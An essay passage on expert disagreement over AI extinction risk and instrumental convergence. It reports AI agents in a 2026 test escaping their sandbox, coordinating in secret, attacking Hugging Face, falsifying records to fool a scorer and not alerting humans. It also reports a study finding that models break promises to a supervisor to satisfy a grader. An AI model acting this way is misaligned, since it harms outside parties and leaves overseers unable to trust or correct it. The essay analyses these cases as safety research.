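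Running a service for the public does teach relevant things, such as how systems fail in use and how quickly a company can shut one down. But it is an odd requirement for taking part in a debate about extinction. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who both signed the extinction statement, have founded companies with products and very many customers, and Jordan distrusts them for other reasons. Hinton had also worked in industry. PBS introduced him in 2023 as a former vice president and engineering fellow at Google. Jordan's criticism of the steps of the argument matters more, because their soundness doesn't depend on who makes the argument.

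The software engineer Bryan Cantrill made the general case most clearly in *Fool's Expertise* (2026), a post on the blog The Observation Deck. Catastrophes, he wrote, involve long chains of causes that run through several domains, and a person who fully understands one link may not understand the chain. This is why the US agency that investigates transport accidents sends teams of specialists from many fields. Cantrill cited Hinton as an expert who ignored this when, in 2016, he advised hospitals to stop training radiologists without finding out what they do besides reading images. He cited RAND's study of extinction as a good example. Its researchers consulted eleven colleagues, including six experts in biotechnology and two in nuclear weapons, and deliberately consulted nobody in AI.

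RAND had a good reason for that choice, but the reason doesn't support Cantrill's argument. The researchers wanted to avoid predicting how AI would develop, so they asked only what abilities an AI would need to kill everyone. Somebody still has to judge whether AI will have those abilities, and a virologist is no better placed to judge that than Hinton is to judge viruses. If expertise in one step toward extinction doesn't qualify a person to judge the whole sequence, then experts on pathogens and warheads aren't qualified either.

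Gary Marcus drew a more useful distinction, between kinds of claim rather than kinds of people. Jacob Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in all, so Marcus accepted his account of what people there believe. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported that account and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Marcus saw much less reason to think that such people understand the world outside their technical work, and he thought they knew nothing about war. By this standard, Hubinger's statement is good evidence that he is worried but weak evidence for the 10 percent figure. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, so the same standard also weakens his own claims about how a war against machines would go.

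### Epistemic trespassing

Philosophers call the fault these critics found in Hinton "epistemic trespassing." Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, applies the term to people who are competent to judge questions in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack that competence. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not work.

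Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, and an expert in it as someone with enough evidence to answer them reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He calls a question hybridized if answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. One example is what killed the dinosaurs, which takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography to answer. Whether AI will cause human extinction is plainly another. An expert who answers such a question and realises that she lacks relevant evidence or skills from another field has a reason to be less confident in her answer.

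She can escape this conclusion if she has a good defence, and Ballantyne considers three:

- The other field has nothing relevant to contribute.
- Her own field's evidence settles the question by itself.
- Her skills carry over to the other field.

He thinks these seldom work. Hinton can't use either of the first two, since biology and politics obviously bear on extinction and no result in deep learning settles it. The third conflicts with a century of psychological experiments, which suggest that skills transfer much less well to distant subjects than to similar tasks. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth, but the new task was almost the same as the old one. Someone with no record of good judgment in a distant subject also has little way of knowing whether their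 skills have transferred to it at all.

By Ballantyne's standard, Hinton should hold his estimate tentatively. He puts the risk of human extinction from AI over the next few decades at 10 to 20 percent. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called that figure "not grounded on science". Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

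This reply partly succeeds. Ballantyne objects to confident answers but doesn't object to raising a question, and a person who says 10 to 20 percent is hardly confident that extinction will happen. But that range rules out a risk of one in a thousand, and ruling it out takes knowledge of more than neural networks. The bus comparison also assumes what Huang disputed, because people would stay off the bus on the assumption that whoever gave them the figure knew something about its brakes.

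An expert who is trespassing on another field can learn that field, retreat to a narrower question that her own field can answer, or make her claim conditional, as RAND's researchers did when they described what an AI could do if it had certain abilities. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, describes Ballantyne's essay as a long argument for staying in one's lane, and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That is a good question, since a group that sets its own boundaries can dismiss everyone outside them. But Smith misses Ballantyne's conclusion that most important questions probably require trespassing and that people should do it with others. A colleague from the other field can check whether an answer sounds right.

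Bengio has done something like this. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu as well as Hinton. A list of advisers doesn't prove that anyone took their advice, but this arrangement is better than a laureate speaking alone. The competence argument is therefore weaker against Bengio than it was in 2023, as Jordan's milder treatment of him also suggests.

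### Goldman's five sources

A reader with no training in any of these fields still has to decide how much to believe Hinton and how much to believe LeCun. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up this problem of a layperson facing two experts who contradict each other. He lists five possible sources of evidence for trusting one more than the other:

1. The arguments each expert gives for their own view and against their rival's.
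2. Agreement from other supposed experts on one side or the other.
3. Appraisals of the experts' expertise by people qualified to judge it, including formal credentials.
4. Evidence of the experts' interests and biases on the question.
5. Evidence of the experts' past track records.

Fame rests mostly on credentials, and it does very little to settle this disagreement. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for the same body of work. The award shows that other computer scientists rated all three highly on neural networks, but it doesn't help in choosing between their views on extinction. Hinton's Nobel Prize was also for work on neural networks, so it adds a second judgment about the same subject.

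Agreement can also mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand followers add no evidence, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. A second expert's agreement is new evidence only if she would be more likely to share the first expert's belief when it is true than when it is false. Hinton and Bengio each gave their own reasons, so neither is a mere follower, but they have been colleagues for decades, so the second one's warning adds less evidence than the first's.

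Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources. A layperson in 2000 could not check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to. Anyone can later answer some questions that only specialists can answer now. A forecast of extinction can't be confirmed this way, because nobody would be alive to check it if it came true. Forecasts about what AI will be able to do next year can be checked, and they are the closest thing to a track record that either side has.

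Readers can still weigh the arguments, though Goldman warns that laypeople often cannot check an expert's premises and must judge indirectly, for instance by noticing that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. He adds that quick, polished replies may show only that someone is a practised debater. But much of the dispute about extinction is less technical than the disputes he had in mind. A reader needs no mathematics to ask whether companies in a race would stop for safety, or whether LeCun's turbojets are a good comparison. Readers who can follow the reasoning have less need to rely on Hinton's or LeCun's authority.

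### What Hinton is in a position to know

Hinton's warning combines several claims, and he has much more authority on some than on others. He is well placed to judge how fast neural networks improve, because he knows the methods and can tell a real advance from a trick better than most people. But the pace also depends on money, chips and electricity, which are subjects for economists and engineers. He has also acknowledged that events surprised him. When PBS asked whether the field had gone as he expected, he said that it had until very recently, and he described himself to The New Yorker as "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". The astonishment of someone who has worked on a technology for 40 years should carry some weight, but it also shows that his earlier sense of the pace was wrong, which is a reason for caution about his new one.

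His expertise is most relevant to whether digital copies can pool what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. Suppose two identical copies each read a different book and work out how their weights should change. If they average the changes and both apply the result, each has learned something from both books. Developers do this routinely when they train one large model on thousands of processors. People cannot do it because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to share what they know slowly, in words.

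Jordan's summary gets this part of Hinton's argument wrong, because Hinton does not rest his case on having worked out how the brain works. He told PBS that he used to build computer models of learning in the hope of understanding the brain better. He was alarmed by the thought that digital networks differ from the brain and may be better at some things. The University of Toronto's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* describes this as an unexpected advantage over human intelligence. The pooling step is therefore credible, and it is ordinary practice. Jordan's objection to the last step is stronger. A system that has absorbed what thousands of copies read will know more than any person, but it doesn't follow that it will reason better or progress exponentially.

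It is harder to say who is competent to judge whether trained systems acquire goals of their own. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's view that an AI could turn on humanity without anyone misusing it, because it "may derive subgoals" that make it want people gone. Part of this is a question about training, which people who train networks can test. Another part is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. That thesis rests on abstract reasoning about agents, which a deep learning researcher need not have studied. Ball's point about consciousness matters less here than it may seem, because a dangerous subgoal would not require consciousness any more than a chess program needs it to give up a pawn to win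 a rook.

Hinton has the least authority on whether institutions would respond in time. "I'm not a policy guy," he told the *Guardian* in May 2023, in a remark that Fortune (2023) repeated. He still makes political judgments. He told an audience that competition between companies, and between countries like the United States and China, made the development of AI inevitable, according to MIT Sloan, and he found some hope in the fact that everyone faces the same risk. Both ideas are reasonable, but historians of arms control know far more than he does about when rivals restrain themselves. An estimate of extinction risk depends heavily on how institutions would respond, so the competence argument weakens his 10 to 20 percent figure most on this question.

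The dissenters' remarks about one recent incident show how much depends on institutions. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cantrill blamed an ordinary containment failure. Jordan blamed bad engineering, saying that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go. Ball cites Mitchell, who pointed out that the company had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. They are probably right that careful engineers could have prevented it, but one of the world's leading AI companies was not careful, and people keep making ordinary mistakes. The incident weakens the case for expecting institutions to cope, though it doesn't make Hinton any better qualified to judge them.

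### The same test for the dissenters

LeCun likened existential fears about AI to an "apocalyptic cult", TIME reported. Ng told the Senate that the chance of a rogue AI gaining the means to kill everyone was one in 10 million, and Jordan calls superintelligence science fiction. Like the warnings, these responses reach beyond machine learning, the field in which all three men specialize. LeCun's argument that the wish to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals is a claim about evolutionary biology, and Ng's estimate also falls well outside his expertise. Jordan can claim more breadth because he now holds a research chair in Paris on markets and learning and studies AI as an economic phenomenon, though this helps him assess companies and incentives rather than pathogens.

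People who worry about AI made this point early. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) classes sceptics who are accomplished AI researchers but have never worked on safety as "Wrong Experts". It argues that knowing everything about cement doesn't make someone an expert on where to put the emergency exits. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) applies Ballantyne's term to sceptics who assume that skill in one domain is enough for questions that span several.

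The warners and their critics do not have quite the same burden of proof, however. The warners have to defend every step in the chain of events they predict, so a critic can rule it out from within one field by showing that one necessary step will not happen. If LeCun could prove that no machine will ever outsmart people, he could dismiss a takeover by superhuman AI without knowing any biology or politics. But he expects machines to outsmart people eventually. Although his doubts about language models are within his field, he bases his confidence about control on how engineers and companies will then behave, which is outside it.

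A dissenter might also use Ballantyne's first defence and argue that there is nothing to learn from the study of extinction risk. Ballantyne allows this in clear cases. He admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but dismisses them because he has good reason to think their methods unreliable. He warns, though, that calling a field worthless is much easier than being right about it, and that a fair verdict normally takes a lot of work. Ng at least asked people for their reasons, whereas calling them a cult shows no such effort. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient and think that people can justify trespassing more often than most philosophers have recognised. They still require a trespasser to know how and to whom to defer, by which they mean taking other people's opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously. Cho, who would not even tell people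 his own view of the risk, does best by these standards.

Discounting both sides for straying from their field does not show that the risk is negligible. Suppose someone put the chance of extinction at 2 percent before hearing from any famous scientist, then moved to 8 percent because of Hinton. If Hinton's name should have counted for nothing, that person should go back to 2 percent. The competence argument gives no reason to go from there to one in 10 million.

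### Who would be inside the field

The obvious candidates for experts on extinction risk are people who study the safety of advanced AI for a living. Field (2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, including some safety researchers, and asked how well they knew certain ideas. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract says that just 21 percent had heard of it, but this can't be right if the other 37 percent claimed to know at least a little about it.) The respondents who were least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. On a scale from 1 to 5, academics gave an average of 3.27 to the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, while safety researchers gave it 1.57. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about the harder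 topics in machine learning, though this gap was smaller.

Understanding the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to go into safety research, and those who think it nonsense seldom make a career of it. Similarly, theologians are more likely than other scholars to believe in God, but few people treat that as strong evidence that God exists. Field's survey cannot separate the two explanations. About ten safety researchers answered it, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship programme with which Field was affiliated, and only a tenth of the people he wrote to replied. A better test would teach the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers with no prior interest in safety, then compare the two halves a year later. Field did assign his respondents short passages at random, but a few minutes of reading is too little to make them experts.

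Goldman points out that a bias shared by a whole discipline is harder for outsiders to detect than one person's financial interest, because the colleagues they would ask for a second opinion share it. He mentions research communities that habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding. Safety researchers could be doing this. Researchers who build AI have the opposite bias to guard against, because few people like to think their life's work is dangerous.

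The charge of selection applies less to forecasters, because most of them did not take up forecasting out of fear of AI. In the 2022 tournament, those with strong records thought extinction much less likely than the AI experts did. But they earned those records on events that happen often enough to score, many of them only months away, and extinction within a century has little in common with such events. Ballantyne's doubts about whether skills carry over apply to them as much as to Hinton.

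Security specialists are closer to part of the problem, since they know how intruders get into systems and how organisations fail to notice. They too chose a job that consists of imagining attacks, but attacks actually happen, so a specialist who raises false alarms every week or misses a real break-in finds out fairly soon, and so does the employer. Whether a field attracts worried people matters less than whether events correct them when they are wrong. No event has yet corrected anyone's estimate of extinction risk. Safety researchers do get corrected on smaller questions, because they can put a trained model in a test environment and see whether it resists being switched off or hides what it is doing. Those results deserve more trust than the same researchers' estimates of extinction risk, and they bear directly on whether capable machines would seek power.

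## Whether capable machines would seek power

Yann LeCun expects machines to outsmart people eventually, but he doesn't expect them to want to rule anyone. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. People assume a very intelligent machine would want power, they wrote, because intelligence helped our often violent primate ancestors dominate one another. LeCun made the same case at the Munk Debate in 2023, and that spring he wrote on Twitter that a machine would want to take over only if someone had specifically designed it to.

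His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The wish to dominate comes from human evolution as a social species.
2. It is separate from intelligence, which helps an agent reach a goal but does not supply the goal.
3. Machines did not evolve, so they will have only the objectives that engineers build into them.
4. So making machines more capable will not give them a drive to take over.

LeCun and Zador supported the first two premises with examples from animals. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals, but they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species fight over access to females, which suggested to LeCun and Zador that the drive for dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. A few species can't prove much, but the claim is modest, and people who fear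 AI can accept it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best known of them, argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which is close to LeCun's second premise.

The argument leaves out that people can harm orangutans without wanting to dominate them. Orangutans are critically endangered, largely because people clear their forests for timber and palm oil.

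### Subgoals that nobody built in

The main reply to LeCun is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which contradicts his third premise. According to this thesis, a machine could acquire dangerous aims that no engineer gave it, because they help it achieve the goal it already has. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot that exists only to play chess. Unless its designers took special care, he wrote, such a robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, all in order to win more chess games.

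Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He listed five aims that would help an agent with almost any final goal: surviving, keeping its goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He claimed only that these aims are useful for a wide range of goals and situations. An agent whose goal is to switch itself off, for example, has no use for survival.

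If the thesis is right, LeCun's conclusion can be false even if his first two premises are true. A machine could seek power without wanting to dominate, just as someone who hates driving might still buy a car to get to work. The thesis also gives capability a larger role than LeCun does. A weak chess program cannot work out that losing its power supply would end its games, but a more capable one might.

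### The coffee robot

LeCun shared the 2019 article on Facebook, and several leading researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Stuart Russell, who later signed the extinction statement, asked them to imagine a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the chance that the person switches it off before it delivers the coffee is *p*, a robot that leaves the person alone succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, while one that presses the button always succeeds. Pressing the button carries no penalty in this toy world, so it is the better plan whenever *p* is above zero. Russell pointed out that nobody had given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

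Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five answers:

- Once the coffee arrives, the robot no longer has a reason to stay on, and you can turn it off.
- Nobody would be stupid enough to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Competent engineers would be able to add new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved.
- Any machine is open to physical attack, and the attacker need not be clever, since a virus can kill a person.
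- A second machine built only to stop the first would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The first answer is correct about a single cup of coffee, but it leaves the robot a reason to resist until it has brought the coffee. The second is his main answer. In the toy example, where the coffee is worth 1, engineers could subtract a penalty *c* from the robot's reward whenever it harmed anyone. The robot would then press the button only if *p* were greater than *c*, so a large enough penalty would keep it from doing so. LeCun compared leaving out such terms to building a car without brakes.

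Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan for a real robot, since people would retaliate. He said an all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to protect itself, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Preventing this with penalties is difficult because a penalty for harming people does not cover force fields. The engineers would need another penalty for those, and then one for whatever the robot finds next.

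Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values. Russell said people do it all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since dropped time spent on the app as a criterion too. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that was not very smart but reached billions of people. LeCun saw nothing remarkable in that. He said people correct bad side effects when they appear, as they have always corrected companies and governments with laws.

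By the end, LeCun thought they might agree on a good deal, including that people must be able to change a machine's objectives when they go wrong, because nobody can predict everything a fixed set of incentives will do. He thought they differed over the risk of accidentally building a machine with a bad objective that nobody could change and enough power to threaten everyone. Bengio, who was not yet warning of extinction, thought it reasonable to hope that people would learn to align machines with human values. But he worried that as machines and companies grow more powerful, each mistake will do more damage and leave less time to correct it. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not. A 0.1 percent chance of failure is ten thousand times the risk estimate that Andrew Ng later gave the Senate.

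Alexander Turner, who has since proved theorems on the subject, was unimpressed by both sides. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* he wrote that "confusion hangs thick in the air", though he agreed more often with Russell and Bengio. Russell did establish that, at least in principle, a machine needs no built-in wish for power to act against people. LeCun was also right that this does not show how often real engineers would build such a machine. But the Facebook example supports him less than he thought. Facebook's engineers could change the ranking system because it did not predict that they would. A capable planner whose goal was to maximise clicks would have a reason to stop them, since clicks would fall once they changed its goal.

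Some philosophers dispute that last step. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that when an agent gives up a goal, it is not failing to take a required means to any goal it has. If this is right, rationality does not require a machine to protect its goals, and LeCun's third answer looks stronger. But engineers need to know what a trained machine will do, which the argument does not address. A planner that scores options by expected clicks will give a low score to letting engineers change its goal, even if letting them would not be irrational.

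### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun then proposed a kind of machine with the safeguards built in. He described it in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and in talks the following year he called it objective-driven AI. The machine observes its surroundings and generates possible series of actions. A world model, the part that has learned how things behave, predicts what each series would lead to. The machine then scores each prediction and carries out the series with the lowest score. Part of the score measures how far the machine is from finishing its task. The rest comes from guardrails, which raise the score for anything dangerous.

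A household robot might have two ways to bring coffee across a crowded room. Pushing straight through has a task cost of 1 because it is quick, and a guardrail cost of 100 because someone could get hurt. Walking around has a task cost of 3 and no guardrail cost. The robot chooses the lower total, 3 rather than 101, and walks around. LeCun contrasts this with a language model, which produces its answer piece by piece with nothing to ensure that the whole answer obeys a rule. People can often talk a language model out of its rules, but they could not do that to the robot, because its guardrails are part of how it chooses rather than instructions it has read.

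That would be a real advantage, but a guardrail is only as good as the way the machine measures danger. If a robot measures it by the force of a collision, the guardrail won't stop it from handing boiling coffee to a toddler. Bengio's comparison with corporate lawyers applies to this design too, and a better planner will find more loopholes. LeCun said in 2019 that part of the objective would have to be trainable, so that people could teach a machine to behave without rewriting its code. That seems sensible, but engineers would then have to find out what the machine had learned.

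The design is also more vulnerable to Russell's argument than the systems LeCun was defending in 2019. He said then that developers train AI systems in advance, and that the finished systems carry out their tasks without regard to the objective, so they can't think of new ways to pursue it. That was a fair answer at the time, but an objective-driven machine searches for the best way to pursue its objective the whole time it is running. If its world model is accurate enough, it will predict that a robot can't deliver coffee after someone switches it off. Only the guardrails would keep it from acting on that prediction.

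LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop AI with world models. Meanwhile, most of the agents companies use run on language models, which he called "intrinsically unsafe" in 2023. He seemed less worried about them in Seoul in October 2026. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a report on a Korean news site, quotes him as saying that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

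### Counting possible goals

How likely a machine is to seek power depends on which goals it might have. Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on, which lets it choose among outcomes B, C and D. Its goal is to bring about one of these four outcomes, and each is equally likely to be the goal. Shutting down is best only if the goal is A, so the machine does better to stay on in three cases out of four, although none of the goals includes survival. If staying on gave it a choice of *n* outcomes, the proportion would be *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99 cases out of 100 when *n* is 99.

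Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) for Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds where an agent chooses actions to move between states and collects a reward in each one. Their proof does not require every goal to be equally likely. Any four different rewards can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on A in 6 of them and on B, C or D in the other 18, so three times as many versions of the goal favour staying on.

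The theorem extends this to any such world where one action leaves open a copy of everything that another leaves open, and more besides. At least as many arrangements of the rewards then favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues defined an agent's power, roughly, as the average reward it could get from its position across many possible goals. If each reward in the example is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that shuts down gets 1/2 on average, while one that stays on can take the best of three rewards and averages 3/4, so it has more power by this definition.

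Two philosophers have argued that such results offer little support for fears of catastrophe. David Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), and J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), point out that a machine's goals will not be random. Developers train a system toward particular behaviour and keep the versions that show it. If training made A the goal 97 times in 100 and each of the others once in 100, staying on would be best in 3 cases out of 100 instead of 75. Gallow then assumed random goals for the sake of argument, and still found only some of the tendencies Bostrom had predicted. An agent with random goals would lean toward keeping those goals, leaving less to chance, and keeping more choices open. He found no general tendency to gather resources or to survive.

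The count also depends on how one lists the outcomes. Someone could divide shutting down into three outcomes (off in the kitchen, off in the hall, off on the charger), and the two options would then have the same number of outcomes. Turner and colleagues avoid arbitrary lists by fixing the states of the world in advance, but a real machine's world has no predefined list of states.

The critics are right that the theorem can't forecast what a trained machine will do, but that doesn't mean training makes machines safer than a random draw would. Developers reward agents for finishing long tasks despite obstacles and give no reward to agents that give up. Such training could favour staying switched on and gathering resources more strongly than chance would. Researchers have to study trained machines to find out whether it does.

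### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next, based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is from the safety group Redwood Research.

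About 1,200 of the agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. This began because some of their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the proof without breaking into anything. But the paper describing the tests had led them to believe that a scorer would check their records and fail them for using the wrong method. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could have handed in their answers and passed. Instead they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face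 mainly to look for clues.

The investigators had an AI system sort the reasons for joining the attack that 100 of the agents gave in their written reasoning. Each agent could be counted under more than one reason. Getting information about the scorer or access to it was a reason for 97 agents, getting solutions or records of earlier attempts for 89, a broader interest in passwords or shared computing resources for 66, and helping other agents for 21. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, so the numbers are rough.

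LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the incident. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said (Forlini, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yann LeCun has ‘zero concerns’ about human extinction*). He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test agents, and said such incidents were totally preventable.

He was right about the sandboxes, as the software store was not designed to keep its users apart. Agents gained full control of it in late June, and less than two weeks later OpenAI wiped it and restarted its experiments. But the agents were not doing exactly what OpenAI had asked, because their instructions limited them to the specified flaw. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going beyond the task. One wrote that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible,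 peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it, but that was rare. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only a handful that considered it.

Flaws in the sandbox explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Why they tried matters for prevention, because agents that look for gaps will find some that their developers missed. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed further hacks. Ma reports that some took place after the company had added safeguards in response to the July attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

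LeCun's account of the incident also fits badly with his earlier argument. In 2019 he told Russell that instrumental convergence would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. He now says that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, people who cannot keep their current agents in a sandbox may build much more capable ones.

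Michael Jordan, who blamed bad engineering, also told Cerf that OpenAI had been running "rather stupid experiments" that let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them. The instructions did not encourage the attack, but the training may have. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, and about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent". Setting thousands of persistent agents to work on impossible tasks was bad practice, as Jordan says, but nobody at OpenAI meant to encourage an attack on another company. If ordinary training encouraged one by accident, engineers can put a harmful aim into a machine without knowing it, which LeCun's third premise rules out.

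Hinton sees the incident as an example of a machine deriving harmful subgoals from the goal people gave it. He agrees with Ng that a really smart AI, told to reduce carbon dioxide, would understand that nobody wanted it to get rid of people. But he told the *Atlantic* that present systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal they have, not about human well-being, Ma reports. The ExploitGym agents fit this description fairly well. OpenAI wanted them to pass a test, and from that goal they derived the subgoals of understanding the scorer, then getting into Hugging Face, then collecting the passwords they needed. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that a chess robot would break into other machines.

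Hinton also said that the agents conspired to deceive human researchers, but the evidence for this is weaker. The agents worked hard to falsify their own records, and at least 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contain some falsified output. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and mild attempts to deceive people, such as a misleading description on a malicious file. The investigators relied on another AI system to search more than a thousand very long records, and they warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. This is slight evidence against LeCun's hope that one machine could police another, although this system was not built for that purpose.

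The incident supports only part of Bostrom's list. The agents gathered passwords and computing resources that would help with many different tasks, but they showed little interest in survival. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One hesitated because it had a large budget left, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents near the end of their runs passed their notes to others. They apparently valued continuing to run only while it could help someone pass. LeCun had made the same point about a robot that has delivered its coffee. A proper test of instrumental convergence would also need agents with very different final goals, but these agents were all trying to pass the same set of tests. Because the tests were about hacking, hacking something else was close to what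 they were already doing.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. The attack is a useful warning about how agents treat rules that keep them from a good score. It is much weaker evidence about what agents would do with real power, because each of these agents was pursuing little more than a passing score for itself or other agents.

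### Learning to please the grader

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. A study published the same month as the attack looked at a simpler case. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often assigns the rewards. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

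*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model cares about its score or only about what its developers want. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders value honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a situation in which they could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that cares about its score would follow the grader in each case, and one that cares only about its developers' wishes would follow the leaders.

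The researchers tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

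The late version's behavior therefore depended far more on what it believed about the grader. The same pattern appeared, though more weakly, in trivial matters of coding style. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions tended to favor the grader's preferences more over those of users or developers, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate test, the researchers used an open OpenAI model that had been deliberately trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

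These models were not finished products, and safety training might have reduced the effect. Højmark and colleagues doubt that it would eliminate the effect, since a model that seeks a high score will also do well in safety training. The trend was stronger on some sets of tasks than on others. Some models recognised that they were taking a test and chose the answer they thought would look good. The method also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from changing it. A model of the second kind would be more dangerous, because it would have no reason to behave well once nobody could correct it.

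The study counts against LeCun's third premise in the sense his conclusion requires, which is that machines pursue only the goals their engineers intended. Nobody at OpenAI intended o3 to break promises to satisfy a grader. The premise still holds in a weaker sense, because engineers chose what to reward and the model learned from those rewards. LeCun's own design might do better. Its engineers would write some of the objectives directly into the running machine, where they could read them, and only the trainable part could go wrong in the way that o3 did. No one can test this until someone builds such a machine that plans as well as OpenAI's agents.

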